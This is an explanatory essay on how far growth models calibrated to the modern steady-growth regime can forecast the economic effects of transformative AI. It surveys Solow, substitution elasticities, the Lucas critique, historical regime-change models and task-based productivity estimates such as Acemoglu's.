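# The limits of economic theory for forecasting transformative AI: which conclusions survive when growth regimes change

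## Growth regimes and the models fitted to them

A growth model is a small set of equations that relates an economy's output to the workers, machines and knowledge that produce it. Economists now use such models to forecast how artificial intelligence will affect incomes, wages and profits. The numbers in these models come mostly from rich countries since the late nineteenth century, when output per person grew at a steady pace and workers received a steady share of output. A long period like this, in which output, population and wages follow a stable course, is called a growth regime. Transformative AI means AI that can replace human labor widely enough to end the steady growth rate or the steady division of income. Economists who forecast its effects therefore have to apply a model outside the regime its numbers came from.

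### The modern regime

US income per person rose from about $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014, in inflation-adjusted dollars. Jones (2015), in *The Facts of Economic Growth*, puts the average growth rate at about 2% a year. The rate varied little, averaging 1.76% from 1870 to 1929 and 2.23% from 1929 to 2007. Income per person fell by nearly 20% in four years during the Great Depression, but by 1939 it was passing its old peak. A straight line fitted in 1929 to the logarithm of US income per person since 1880, and extended to 1987, would have missed that year's income per person by only about 5%.

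Growth was not steady over longer periods. In the historical data that Jones uses, income per person in Western Europe and the United States doubled between the year 1 and 1820, then rose more than twentyfold in under two centuries. Growth averaged 0.15% a year between 1500 and 1820, 1.24% from 1820 to 1900 and 1.94% over the following century. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in their survey of the field, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, call constant exponential growth "a recent historical anomaly". Economists have several theories of how the earlier regimes ended.

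Differences of a few percentage points in annual growth become large when compounded over many years. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, advise asking how much richer people will be in 15 years before working out the growth rate this implies. At an annual growth rate g, output after T years is (1 + g)^T times its starting level.

| Growth per year | Output after 15 years | Output after 30 years |
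|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3 times today's | 1.8 times |
| 4.7% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 16.6% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 30% | 51 times | 2,620 times |

A doubling in 15 years therefore requires growth of 4.7% a year, more than twice the historical pace. If growth stayed at 2% for the first five years, it would have to average about 6% over the remaining ten. At 16.6% a year, income per person would rise in about 18 years by the same factor as it did in the United States from 1870 to 2014. The bottom row shows the usual threshold for explosive growth, which is world output growing about ten times faster than it does today.

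In 1961 the economist Nicholas Kaldor proposed a set of "stylized facts", including steady growth, that any theory of growth should reproduce. *Growth and the Kaldor Facts* (Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi, 2019) restates them. Output per worker and capital per worker grow at rates that show no trend, while the return on capital, the ratio of capital to output and the share of income going to capital stay level. The last three are linked because the capital share equals the return multiplied by the ratio. In the paper's trend lines for the postwar United States, the gross return is 11.1% a year and capital is 2.89 times annual output, so owners of capital receive 32% of income and workers receive 68%.

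Kaldor's article contained no systematic data, so Herrendorf and colleagues checked his list of facts against American and British records since the Second World War. They judged it a reasonable first approximation, with exceptions. Growth per worker has slowed in both countries since the 1970s. Britain's capital-to-output ratio has risen, mainly because houses became expensive, and the American labor share has fallen since 1990. Jones, using a different measure, reports that the American labor share averaged 65.8% between 1948 and 2000 and was 61.3% by 2012.

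Other economists are more critical. Smith (2019) describes an early test on US data for 1900 to 1953 that found significant trends in most of the supposedly constant ratios, though not in the wage share. Kraemer (2010) disputes the constancy of the wage share too, arguing that income shares fluctuate so strongly over the long run that the main theories of growth and distribution rest on a questionable assumption. The postwar American figures moved by a few percentage points over decades, so constancy can hold as an approximation but not as a law of nature.

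### Why capital alone runs out of steam

The standard model behind these facts dates from 1956, when Solow, in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth*, asked what happens when a society saves a fixed fraction of its output and turns the savings into capital: machines, buildings and tools. Write k for capital per worker, f(k) for output per worker, s for the fraction saved and n for the growth rate of the workforce. Then

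change in k = s·f(k) − n·k

The term s·f(k) is new capital per worker. The term n·k is the capital that new workers need to be as well equipped as everyone else. Capital per worker rises whenever saving exceeds that amount.

Capital per worker, k, cannot rise forever if returns diminish. With the common choice f(k) = k^(1/3), doubling k doubles the requirement n·k but raises output, and so saving, by only 26%. A worker's second computer adds less than the first because there is still only one person to use them. Eventually the requirement catches up with saving, k stops rising, and total output grows only as fast as the workforce. A higher saving rate does not prevent this. In this example, output per worker rises by 41% if the saving rate doubles, and then stops rising again.

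In the textbook model, lasting growth in output per worker comes from technology that makes each worker more effective. If technology increases each worker's effectiveness by 2% a year, capital per worker can also grow by 2% a year without becoming more abundant relative to effective labor. Output per worker then grows at the same rate, the return on capital stays constant, and the Kaldor facts follow.

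Solow recognized that he had assumed the curve f(k) flattens enough to meet the line n·k, and he also drew a curve that never meets it. In that second case, each extra machine still adds less than the one before, but saving stays above the requirement at every level of k, and income per head grows without limit. Diminishing returns therefore stop growth only when they are severe enough. If AI lets machines do the work of people, adding machines also adds labor, so the ratio of machines to labor need not rise and the curve need not flatten. Moll and Imas think double-digit growth is extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years, but they grant that nothing in standard growth theory rules it out.

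Economists measure technology's contribution to growth by subtracting from output growth what additional capital and labor can account for. They call the remainder total factor productivity, or TFP. In Jones's accounts for American private business, output per hour grew by 2.5% a year from 1948 to 2013. A rising ratio of capital to output accounted for 0.1 percentage points of this, and changes in the workforce, such as more schooling, accounted for 0.3. TFP accounted for 2.0 points, or 80% of the total, so most of the steady growth that the models reproduce comes from the component they explain least. TFP has long been called the "measure of our ignorance", and the label is fair. When American growth slowed after 1973, the whole slowdown showed up in TFP, and economists still argue about the cause.

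### Substitution and tasks

How severely returns diminish depends on how well machines can substitute for people, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. In an earlier version of their survey, for readers outside economics, Trammell and Korinek (2020) explain that if one input becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, buyers raise the relative quantity they use by σ percent. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero, since nobody buys extra left shoes when they get cheaper. The elasticity between food and other goods is low, so when food was scarce, sellers could charge enough to take a large share of people's incomes. The elasticity between factory goods and handmade goods is high, so as factory goods became plentiful, people spent more of their incomes on them.

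When σ is below 1, each input is essential, and a fixed supply of labor caps output however much capital the economy accumulates. When σ is above 1, capital can replace labor and sustain growth by itself. When σ is exactly 1, output follows the Cobb-Douglas formula, K^a · L^(1−a), where K is capital, L is labor and the exponent a is capital's share of income, which stays the same whatever the amounts of capital and labor. The formula fit Kaldor's list because it keeps those shares constant, and a capital share of about a third explains the exponent in the example above. Studies of the present economy put σ between capital and labor at no more than 1, according to Trammell and Korinek's 2023 version, which treats a rise above 1 as the event that would end the modern regime.

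A single σ for all capital and all labor is too coarse to describe AI, which takes over some kinds of work and leaves others alone. Task-based models treat each kind of work separately. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, defines a task as a type of work, such as reviewing a contract. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) gives the example of tilling soil, which people did first by hand, then with an ox and a plow, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. In these models, labor and capital are perfect substitutes within a task, so the task is automated once capital can do it more cheaply than labor. If a lawyer costs $60 an hour and reviews two contracts in that time, software takes over once it can do a review for less than $30.

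Substitution between tasks is much harder. For example, a well-tilled field yields nothing if no one sows it. Modelers therefore usually set σ across tasks below 1, which makes the unautomated tasks weak links that limit total output. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. The exact value of σ is less settled than the principle. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 and note that published estimates lie on both sides of 1.

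### Calibration and three ways it fails

Calibration means choosing a model's parameters so that it reproduces past data or published estimates. Kydland (2004), in his Nobel lecture *Quantitative Aggregate Theory*, compared a model to a thermometer. A thermometer should give known readings in ice water and boiling water, and a model should likewise give roughly correct answers to questions economists can already answer. For example, if the national accounts show 36% of income going to capital, he sets the Cobb-Douglas exponent a to 0.36.

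The comparison also shows the method's limits. A mercury thermometer that passes both tests will still freeze at about −39°C, and neither test reveals this. Economists distinguish an imprecise estimate, which more data will improve, from misspecification, which is an error in the model's structure. More data from the same regime may never expose a misspecified model, because the error can be harmless until the regime changes. Solow called an assumption "crucial" when a theory's conclusions are sensitive to it. He criticized his predecessors Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar for relying on such an assumption. The economy in their theory was always at risk of tipping into unemployment or inflation, but only because they had assumed that labor could never replace capital in production. The models of Solow's own successors can be criticized in the same way.

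Sometimes a parameter changes. A modeler who set a to capital's average share of income for 1948–2000 in Jones's 2015 figures would have chosen 0.342, and by 2012 the share was 0.387. The model would have understated the effect of doubling the capital stock by only about four percentage points of output. But automation shifts tasks, and the income they earn, from labor to capital, so a forecast that holds a fixed while machines take over most work leaves out that shift.

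A functional form can also fit well near the data but be wrong far from it. Suppose labor is fixed and starts with two-thirds of income. The table uses the standard constant-elasticity formula, which includes Cobb-Douglas as the case σ = 1, to compare a small increase in capital with a very large one.

| σ | Output gain from 10% more capital | Output with 100 times the capital | Labor share with 100 times the capital |
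|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.1% | 1.5 times | 99.5% |
| 1 | 3.2% | 4.6 times | 67% |
| 2 | 3.3% | 16 times | 17% |

The differences in the second column would be too small to distinguish from ordinary noise in economic statistics, but those in the last two columns are large, with labor receiving almost all income in one case and a sixth of it in another.

A model can also leave out a variable altogether. Solow assumed that no scarce resource such as land limits production. That does little harm in a modern economy, where natural resources earn less than 5% of income, but it would have been a serious error in a farming society. If twice as many people with twice as many tools work the same fields, the harvest less than doubles and income per head falls. A model without land cannot show this. Current models may have similar omissions. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes runs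 of GATE, the group's simulation of AI and growth, in which growth can pass 20% a year once AI has automated only 30% of tasks. GATE's builders had expected explosive growth, but not so easily. The economy might behave that way, or GATE might leave out something that slows growth in real economies, and more runs of the model won't show which is true.

In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate published by the magazine Asterisk, the economist Matt Clancy argued that the further a model is taken from the setting it was built to explain, the more likely one of its simplifications is to stop being harmless. His opponent, Tamay Besiroglu, replied that growth accelerated after the invention of farming and again with the Industrial Revolution, so another acceleration would have precedent. Both can be right, because misspecification doesn't by itself favor slow growth. Omitting a constraint on growth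 makes a forecast too high, while holding a parameter fixed when it would change can make it too low, and nobody knows in advance which error a given model contains. Forecasters therefore need predictions that hold whether a parameter changes, the functional form fails or a variable is missing.

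## How economists explain past changes of regime

### The Lucas critique

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas gave the standard warning against assuming that measured relationships will hold under new conditions. *Econometric Policy Evaluation* criticized the models that governments then used to compare policies. One of his main cases was the Phillips curve, the observed tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Most large models of the time implied that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation. Lucas argued that the curve would shift once a government tried to do this.

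His explanation starts with a seller who sees the price of her own product rise. Customers may want more of it, which is a reason to produce more, or all prices may be rising together, which is not. She can't tell which, so she produces somewhat more. Added up over all sellers,

output above trend (%) = b · q · (inflation − expected inflation)

where b measures how strongly sellers respond to a better relative price, and q is the share of a surprise price rise that they put down to their own market. Let b = 1 and q = 0.5, and let everyone expect 2% inflation. A year of 4% inflation then lifts output 1% above trend, and an economist with decades of such data will find a dependable trade-off. If the government now holds inflation at 4%, sellers come to expect 4% and the extra output disappears. Erratic policy also changes the slope, because sellers who see the general price level jump about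 put less of any price rise down to their own market.

The resulting errors can be large. In another of Lucas's examples, firms that expect an investment tax credit to be brief respond about seven times as strongly as firms that expect it to last, because they hurry to buy before it ends. Models that forecast well in the short term can still make these errors. Lucas praised the forecasters' accuracy, but noted that they achieved it by ignoring data from before 1947 and adjusting their equations after each run of errors. Inflation and unemployment did rise together in the 1970s, but Keynesian economists found other causes for that, so the episode is more useful as an illustration of Lucas's reasoning than as proof of his account of what happened.

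Economists call the quantities that stay the same when policy changes "deep" parameters, meaning people's tastes and the technology available to them. Several constants in growth models are not deep in this sense. The saving rate s in Solow's equation depends on people's decisions, and Trammell and Korinek note that it could rise or fall as automation raises the return on capital. Population growth n also depends on parents' decisions. The exponents of a production function and the elasticity of substitution σ are more plausibly deep, since they describe technology.

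But a parameter that stays fixed when monetary policy changes can still shift because of AI. Lucas expected b to be stable only among economies "at a similar level of development", since it depends partly on technical matters such as how well goods keep in storage. He also accepted, in a footnote, that technological change shifts production functions. AI is a technological change, and it may alter σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor. Tastes, such as people's patience, are the most likely to stay fixed, though nobody has observed them at the incomes that explosive growth would bring. Some growth theorists have therefore tried to model the change of regime itself, using one set of equations whose solution moves from stagnation to growth while the parameters stay fixed.

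### More people, more ideas

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, built a simple theory of this kind from two assumptions. One comes from Thomas Malthus: population grows until income per head falls back to a fixed level. Let output be A · P^(2/3), where A is technology, P is population and the amount of land is fixed. Income per head is then A / P^(1/3), so a doubling of A supports eight times as many people at the same income. Kremer's other assumption is that each person has the same small chance of inventing something, and that everyone can use an invention once it exists. More people therefore means faster progress:

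growth rate of A = g · P

growth rate of P = 3 · g · P

The growth rate here doubles whenever population doubles, rather than staying constant as it does under exponential growth, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

Kremer tested this on estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990. In his simplest regression, annual population growth rises by about 0.52 percentage points for each additional billion people. The table compares the regression line with his data for a few dates, and its last row adds current figures.

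| Year | Population (billions) | Growth on Kremer's line | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.09% | 0.06% |
| 1500 | 0.43 | 0.22% | 0.25% |
| 1800 | 0.90 | 0.47% | 0.58% |
| 1900 | 1.63 | 0.85% | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3.02 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4.45 | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 2026 | 8.3 | 4.3% | under 1% |

The table omits catastrophes such as the Black Death, when population shrank. Apart from those, the line fits the data well for nineteen centuries, then stops fitting within two generations.

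Kremer also tested his model against something close to a natural experiment. When the ice caps melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut off the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island from one another. If people make ideas, the regions with more land, and so more people, should have advanced further. By 1500 the regions' technology ranked in the same order as their land area, and the last inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out long before. Kremer puts the probability of that ranking arising by chance at 1 in 120. The simple model fits population density less well. When he set it to match the Old World's density, it gave the Americas about a sixth of their estimated density. The regions also differed in climate, crops and animals, and five cases are too few to separate the effect of population from the effects of other factors.

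Taken literally, the equation implies that population becomes infinite at a finite date. On Kremer's line, the first doubling after 1960 takes 32 years, the next 16 and the next 8, so infinitely many doublings fit into 63 years. In 1960 the engineer Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues did a similar calculation and arrived at Friday, 13 November 2026, which Kremer presumed was a joke.

Kremer himself attributes the line's recent failure to rising income. In the full version of his model, population growth increases with income while people are poor and decreases once they are richer. Technology eventually improves faster than the population can grow, so income rises and birth rates fall. Kremer took this hump-shaped response from earlier theories and from data, so his model reproduces the slowdown but doesn't explain why population growth falls as people get richer.

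In a more general version of his model, research output depends on population raised to one exponent and on existing technology raised to another. Data from either regime alone determine only a combination of the two exponents, but the combination differs between the Malthusian and modern regimes, so he could use both to estimate each exponent separately. The estimates are 1.2 for population and 0.4 for existing technology. With an exponent below 1 on existing technology, steady growth requires an ever-growing number of researchers, which is the central claim of semi-endogenous growth theory. But the calculation assumes that both exponents were the same in both regimes, which is the kind of assumption Lucas warned about.

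### When factories became worth building

In Kremer's theory, growth accelerates continuously. *Malthus to Solow* (Hansen and Prescott 1998; final version 2002) instead explains the Industrial Revolution as a switch between two ways of making the same good. Farms use capital, labor and land, with production-function exponents of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. Factories use only capital and labor, with exponents of 0.4 and 0.6. Productivity improves steadily in both, but at first factories are too unproductive for anyone to build one.

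Let B be the productivity of the factory method, w the wage and r the rent on a unit of capital. A firm that keeps its costs as low as possible will spend 40% of them on capital and 60% on labor, and one unit of output will cost it

(1/B) · (r/0.4)^0.4 · (w/0.6)^0.6

A unit of output sells for 1, so a factory is profitable once

B > (r/0.4)^0.4 · (w/0.6)^0.6

The relevant prices are those in an economy with only farms, where they stay constant. Population growth absorbs every improvement in farming, which keeps the wage flat, and capital grows in line with output, which keeps the rent flat. The right-hand side is therefore fixed while B keeps rising. Suppose, for illustration, that w is 1 and r is 2, the return over a 35-year generation at about 2% annual interest on capital that wears out completely in that time. Factories then become profitable when B passes 2.6. If B starts at 1 and grows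 by 1.2% a year, the rate in Hansen and Prescott's calibration, that takes about 80 years. B would eventually pass the threshold at any positive growth rate, so they call the transition inevitable.

Once factories become profitable, workers and capital move from farms to factories. In the simulation, less than 1% of either remains in farming after three generations. Population growth no longer crowds more workers onto a fixed amount of land, and growth in income per head approaches the steady rate in Solow's model.

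The share of income going to land falls from 30% toward zero during this process, although no parameter has changed. An economist in 1700 who calibrated a model to land's share of income would have used a number that had held for centuries but would soon stop applying. The value of American farmland fell similarly, from 88% of a year's output in 1870 to 9% in 1990. Labor's share stays at 60% throughout the model because Hansen and Prescott gave labor the same exponent in both methods. Their model describes a transition away from land, so it doesn't test what happens when production no longer needs labor. Trammell and Korinek derive a comparable cost threshold for that case.

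The result also depends heavily on the path of B, the productivity of the factory method. Hansen and Prescott set B's growth rate to match growth in rich countries after the Second World War, so the model's modern growth rate is an input. This also means that the factory method improves more than ten times as fast as farming during centuries when nobody uses it. The date of the transition depends on B's starting value. Hansen and Prescott leave out institutions, but suggest that policies that held down factory productivity could explain why industry came to England before China.

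### Why families got smaller

Hansen and Prescott also took the response of population to income from historical data, and said their theory did not explain why population growth eventually falls. In *Population, Technology, and Growth* (1997; final version 2000), Galor and Weil derive the fall from parents' choices. Each child takes a fixed amount of a parent's time, plus more if the parent provides an education. Suppose parents devote 30% of their time to children. If basic care takes 15% per child, each parent raises two children and the population doubles every generation. If parents also spend 15% per child on education, each can raise only one, and the population stays constant.

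Education becomes worthwhile when technology changes quickly. Children can learn farming methods by watching their parents if those methods stay the same for generations, but when methods change quickly, that knowledge goes out of date and children benefit from being able to judge new ones. In the model, parents provide no education until technological progress passes a certain speed. Progress depends on the size of the population and how educated it is. For thousands of years, population and progress rise slowly together while income stays flat. Then progress passes the threshold, and education and technology begin to speed each other up.

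Population growth rises before it falls. At first, higher incomes let parents near subsistence afford more children, as Malthus expected. Once families are comfortably above subsistence, further increases in income no longer raise the total time they spend on children. Education keeps increasing the time each child takes, so parents have fewer children.

The European record follows this pattern. Population growth absorbed about two-thirds of Western Europe's output growth between 1500 and 1820, but only a fifth between 1929 and 1990. In England and Wales, average schooling rose from 2.3 years for people born just after 1800 to 9.1 years for those born around 1900. Annual births in England per thousand women aged 15 to 44 fell from 154 in the 1870s to 109 in the first decade of the twentieth century. Other explanations fit these numbers too. Galor and Weil mention higher wages for women, which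 make time spent on children more expensive, and a change in the direction of money transfers between parents and children.

In their model, population may grow, shrink or stay level after the transition to modern growth. Technological progress speeds up if population grows, slows down if it shrinks and holds constant if it stays level, so the model doesn't establish that modern growth must be steady.

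*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, applied this history to AI. Before about 1880, more ideas led to more output, more output to more people, and more people to more ideas. Falling fertility broke the link from output to people, and growth stopped accelerating. If AI systems could do the work of people in both production and research, extra output could pay for more AI systems and restore the feedback loop. Davidson concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was plausible but far from certain. Stagnation was also plausible, because slower population growth means fewer new researchers. The argument for explosive growth requires AI to replace people very effectively, and past transitions provide no evidence on whether it can.

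### Extrapolating without a mechanism

Other researchers have fitted curves to the long history of world output without modeling household decisions or production. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, divided that history into three periods of roughly constant growth: hunting, farming and industry. Each multiplied world output a few hundred times, and each grew about a hundred times faster than the one before. If the pattern continued, a new mode might appear within the following century, with output doubling in days. Hanson called this a weak suggestion, which is about right, because the typical jump in speed is an average of only two transitions.

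Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a smooth acceleration to world output since 10,000 BC or earlier. At the core of such models is a power law, in which Y is world output:

growth rate of Y = c · Y^m

Growth accelerates as the economy gets larger if m is above zero, fades if m is below zero, and stays constant only if m is exactly zero. That exact requirement helps explain why Roodman finds accelerating growth easier to account for in theory than constant growth. In his model, an explosion of output to infinity is "all but inevitable". Because he also modeled random shocks, he gets a range of dates for the explosion, with a median year of 2047.

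No economy will produce infinite output, so the equation must fail by the date for which it predicts this. But the data do show growth accelerating. Davidson reports that in the series Roodman used, annual growth first passed 0.03% around 5000 BC, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase took more than six thousand years and the second about five hundred. If the pattern continued, growth would reach 30% within decades.

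Roodman's model has overpredicted world growth for about sixty years. Even with data up to 2019, its median prediction for 2020 was 7%, about twice the pace of recent decades. The model predicts growth from the size of the economy and gives no special weight to the fact that growth has stopped rising. Kremer, and Galor and Weil, offer a reason for the error: larger output no longer produces a larger population, and a curve fitted to output alone omits population. If AI restored the feedback, this omission would matter less, but the case for acceleration would then rest on AI, and the curve would add little to it.

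The early data are weak too. DeLong (1998), in *Estimating World GDP*, combined Kremer's population figures with income estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison, which begin in 1820. One of his two methods for earlier dates inferred income from population growth, assuming that the relationship between them had not changed. A series made that way can't independently confirm a theory that links population to output. The main sources also aren't independent of each other. Kremer used the 1978 population atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. According to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a background paper for a book by the philosopher William MacAskill, Maddison also relied heavily on that atlas for everything before 1500. Kremer responded to the concern about bias by arguing that the atlas's compilers seemed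 to assume population jumped after great inventions and then leveled off, which would bias the figures against his theory. That is a fair defense of his regression, but the ancient figures remain just as uncertain.

### Forecasts made at turning points

Economists who lived through the last change of growth regime mostly failed to recognize it. Malthus published his theory of population in 1798, when, as Galor and Weil observe, people had only just begun to escape the trap he described. David Ricardo argued in 1817 that a growing population would push farming onto ever poorer land, raising rents and squeezing profits until investment stopped. In 1848 John Stuart Mill still thought the richest countries were close to a stationary state. Ricardo and Mill both accepted that inventions could postpone the end of growth, but neither foresaw that growth could continue indefinitely. British output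 per hour rose by 44% between 1780 and 1820 and by another 78% by 1870, according to figures that Hansen and Prescott take from Maddison. By 1989 it was 22 times its 1780 level.

These men had good evidence of stagnation. English real wages in the late eighteenth century were about the same as in 1264. In the fifteenth century, when plague had left the population a third below its trend, wages were more than 50% above normal, and from 1450 to 1800 rents rose and fell with population. The English data covered more than five centuries, several times as long as anyone has observed steady growth of 2%.

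The break was also hard to see while it was happening. A rise of 44% over 40 years is about 0.9% a year, well below the modern American pace. The same problem arises with AI. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, fitted a simple statistical model to US growth since late 2020. A single quarter of 10% annualized growth would fall well outside the model's 99% range, but a quarter at 5% would not. A new regime that began gradually could therefore go unrecognized for years.

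Other forecasters have predicted breaks in growth that did not come. In 1938, late in the Great Depression, the Harvard economist Alvin Hansen warned of "secular stagnation". He thought that slower population growth and the end of westward expansion would leave businesses with too little to invest in and cause chronic unemployment. Instead, a baby boom and a long economic boom followed World War II.

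The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the opposite mistake in a 2001 essay, where he argued that accelerating technology let the American economy grow faster than the 3.5% a year that policymakers then considered safe. FAI found that growth exceeded 3.5% in only two years from 2002 to 2024: 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. Kurzweil later argued that official statistics miss most of the value of free digital products. He also maintains that artificial general intelligence is arriving roughly on the schedule he gave in 2005. He could be right about that and still have been wrong about growth, because his growth forecast also required better technology to raise measured output.

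We can't estimate a success rate from these cases, because people remember spectacular errors and nobody has counted the ordinary forecasts. But the cases show why a forecaster's past accuracy is a poor guide to whether they will foresee a change of regime. A forecaster who always predicted that the current regime would continue would have missed the Industrial Revolution despite being right in nearly every decade since the Middle Ages.

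### Learning from very few transitions

World history includes two large accelerations, the arrival of farming and the arrival of industry, and one clear end to an acceleration, when fertility fell. Economists developed every theory described here after all three events, knowing what it had to reproduce. Kremer assumed that richer people have fewer children, Hansen and Prescott chose a factory growth rate that leads to modern growth, and Galor and Weil included a threshold for education. These choices were reasonable, but with so few events a modeler can usually find some mechanism that fits. In *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, Jones (1999) matched much the same history with a model that also gives a central role to institutions, particularly the share of output that inventors receive. None of these models has predicted a transition in advance.

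In each of these theories, the growth rate depends on which inputs expand when output expands. Growth accelerated while higher output led to a larger population, and stopped accelerating when higher output no longer had that effect. Income per head began to rise quickly when production no longer depended on a fixed supply of land. Economists therefore have reason to ask what would happen if an economy could also use its output to produce labor.

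The historical record provides much less evidence about the size of the effect, because the size depends on how well machines replace workers and researchers, and no past transition involved machines that could do most of the work of either. It provides the least evidence about timing. Hansen and Prescott's date depends on how productive factories would have been before anyone had built one, and Roodman's depends on leaving out the fall in fertility. A forecaster can use the long record to set a rough starting probability that growth will change again, but has to get the date from evidence about AI.

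## Partial automation: adding up task savings and hitting weak links

Most evidence about AI's economic effects comes from single tasks, such as answering customers' questions or writing a short program. To forecast the effect on a whole economy, economists need a rule for adding up the savings from each task. The usual rule works when the savings are small but fails when AI makes some tasks almost free while people still do the rest. The forecast then depends on how much the remaining tasks hold output back.

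### Adding up small savings

In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten proved the theorem behind many of these forecasts. If an industry becomes slightly more productive, then

% gain in the economy's TFP = (industry's sales ÷ GDP) × % gain in the industry's productivity

For example, if trucking firms have sales equal to 5% of GDP and learn to deliver the same freight with 1% fewer resources, TFP rises by 0.05%. Some customers will then ship more goods by truck, and some drivers may change jobs, but these adjustments add almost nothing when the change is small, because in an efficient economy a worker or a machine is already worth about as much in one use as in another. A forecaster can therefore ignore how industries fit together and look only at their sales.

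Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied a version of the theorem to tasks instead of industries. His forecast of AI's effect over ten years is the product of four numbers:

20% × 23% × 27% × 53.5% = 0.66%

He estimates that AI could do or speed up tasks that account for 20% of GDP, and that firms will find it worth paying for in 23% of those tasks, or 4.6% of GDP. In these tasks, he expects AI to save 27% of labor costs, which make up 53.5% of the value the tasks add. Multiplying these figures gives a TFP gain of 0.66% after a decade, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. An economy growing at 2% a year grows by 0.66% in about four months.

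Acemoglu first released the paper in 2024. The same year, in *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel put their own numbers into his formula and got a gain ten times as large. The table's figures come from MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator that lets readers try other inputs.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI, as a share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
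| Share of exposed tasks where AI is profitable | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Saving in those tasks | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labor's share of value added | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |
| TFP gain per year, in points | 0.07 | 0.68 | about 10 |

No single input accounts for the gap. If Aghion and Bunel had changed only the exposed share, their estimate would have been 0.2 points a year. Because the formula multiplies its inputs, moderate disagreements compound. If four inputs are each too low by a factor of 1.8, the result is too low by a factor of about ten.

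The largest disagreement is over which tasks AI can affect. The 20% figure comes from Eloundou and colleagues, who asked whether a language model could greatly reduce the time a task takes. Aghion and Bunel preferred a study by Pizzinelli and colleagues, who rated the abilities that work requires and found about 60% of work exposed in the United States. To use this figure, Aghion and Bunel had to assume that the exposed share of tasks is similar to the exposed share of GDP. Estimates also depend heavily on how exposure is counted. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) also draws on Eloundou and colleagues' classification, but counts a whole job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities, which gives about 42% of jobs.

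The 23% figure for profitability comes from a study of computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues. At the prices of the time, AI was worth adopting for only 23% of the vision tasks it could do. Aghion and Bunel point out that keeping that number for ten years assumes AI will not get any cheaper. They are right to object, because although nobody knows how fast prices will fall, no decline at all is the least likely outcome. Svanberg and colleagues project that the share would reach about 50% within a decade if costs fall by 22% a year, and about 80% if they fall by 50% a year.

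The savings figures come from experiments with early AI tools. Acemoglu averaged a 40% productivity gain for analysts and a 14% gain for customer service staff. Aghion and Bunel replaced the 14% with 25%, which the same staff reached after a few months, and added a 56% gain for programmers that Acemoglu had left out because the test task was narrow. All three studies had appeared by 2023, so they measured much weaker AI than firms can buy now. But researchers tend to test AI on tasks that suit it, so the gain across a whole job may be smaller.

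Aghion and Bunel get 0.07 percentage points a year with the lowest inputs they found in the literature and 1.24 with the highest. Filippucci, Gal and Schief started from Acemoglu's method and forecast 0.3 to 0.9 points, according to *奇跡か伝説か* (2025), from the Japanese economics blog himaginary.

All these figures describe a one-time rise in productivity spread over a decade. The extra growth stops once firms have adopted AI wherever it is profitable, unless AI also speeds up research, which the formula leaves out. Aghion and Bunel compared their result with the effects of two earlier technologies. Annual productivity growth rose by 1.3 percentage points in Europe as electricity spread in the 1920s, and by 0.8 points in America between 1996 and 2007 as firms adopted digital technology, but both surges then ended. The comparison suggests that 0.68 points is not unreasonable, though it treats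 everything else that affected productivity in those years as an effect of the technology.

### Where the rule stops working

Hulten's theorem is exact only for very small changes. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) illustrates this by comparing Walmart with the electricity industry, each of which has sales of about 4% of American GDP. A large drop in productivity would do more damage in electricity, because almost nothing could replace it, whereas shoppers could go to other stores if Walmart closed. Hulten's theorem would predict equal damage because the two have equal sales.

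The rule goes wrong because it holds sales shares fixed. When electricity becomes scarce, its price rises so much that people spend more on it in total, which makes each further loss more harmful. Baqaee and Farhi add a second-order term for this effect, which amounts to replacing the starting share with the average of the shares before and after the change. For the oil crisis of the 1970s, the starting share gives a loss of 0.23% of world output and the average share gives 0.61%, which implies that oil's sales share roughly quadrupled.

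Improvements have the opposite effect. If σ is below 1, a task that gets cheaper takes up a smaller share of spending, so improving it further counts for less. One consequence is Baumol's cost disease, which William Baumol described in 1967. A string quartet takes as many players and as many minutes to perform as it did in Mozart's day, so as factories become more productive and wages rise, concerts get more expensive relative to shirts. If people keep going to concerts, such services take up a growing share of spending and slow the economy's average growth. Baqaee and Farhi calculate that this effect lowered American TFP growth by a total of 20 percentage points between 1948 and 2014, or about 0.3 points a year.

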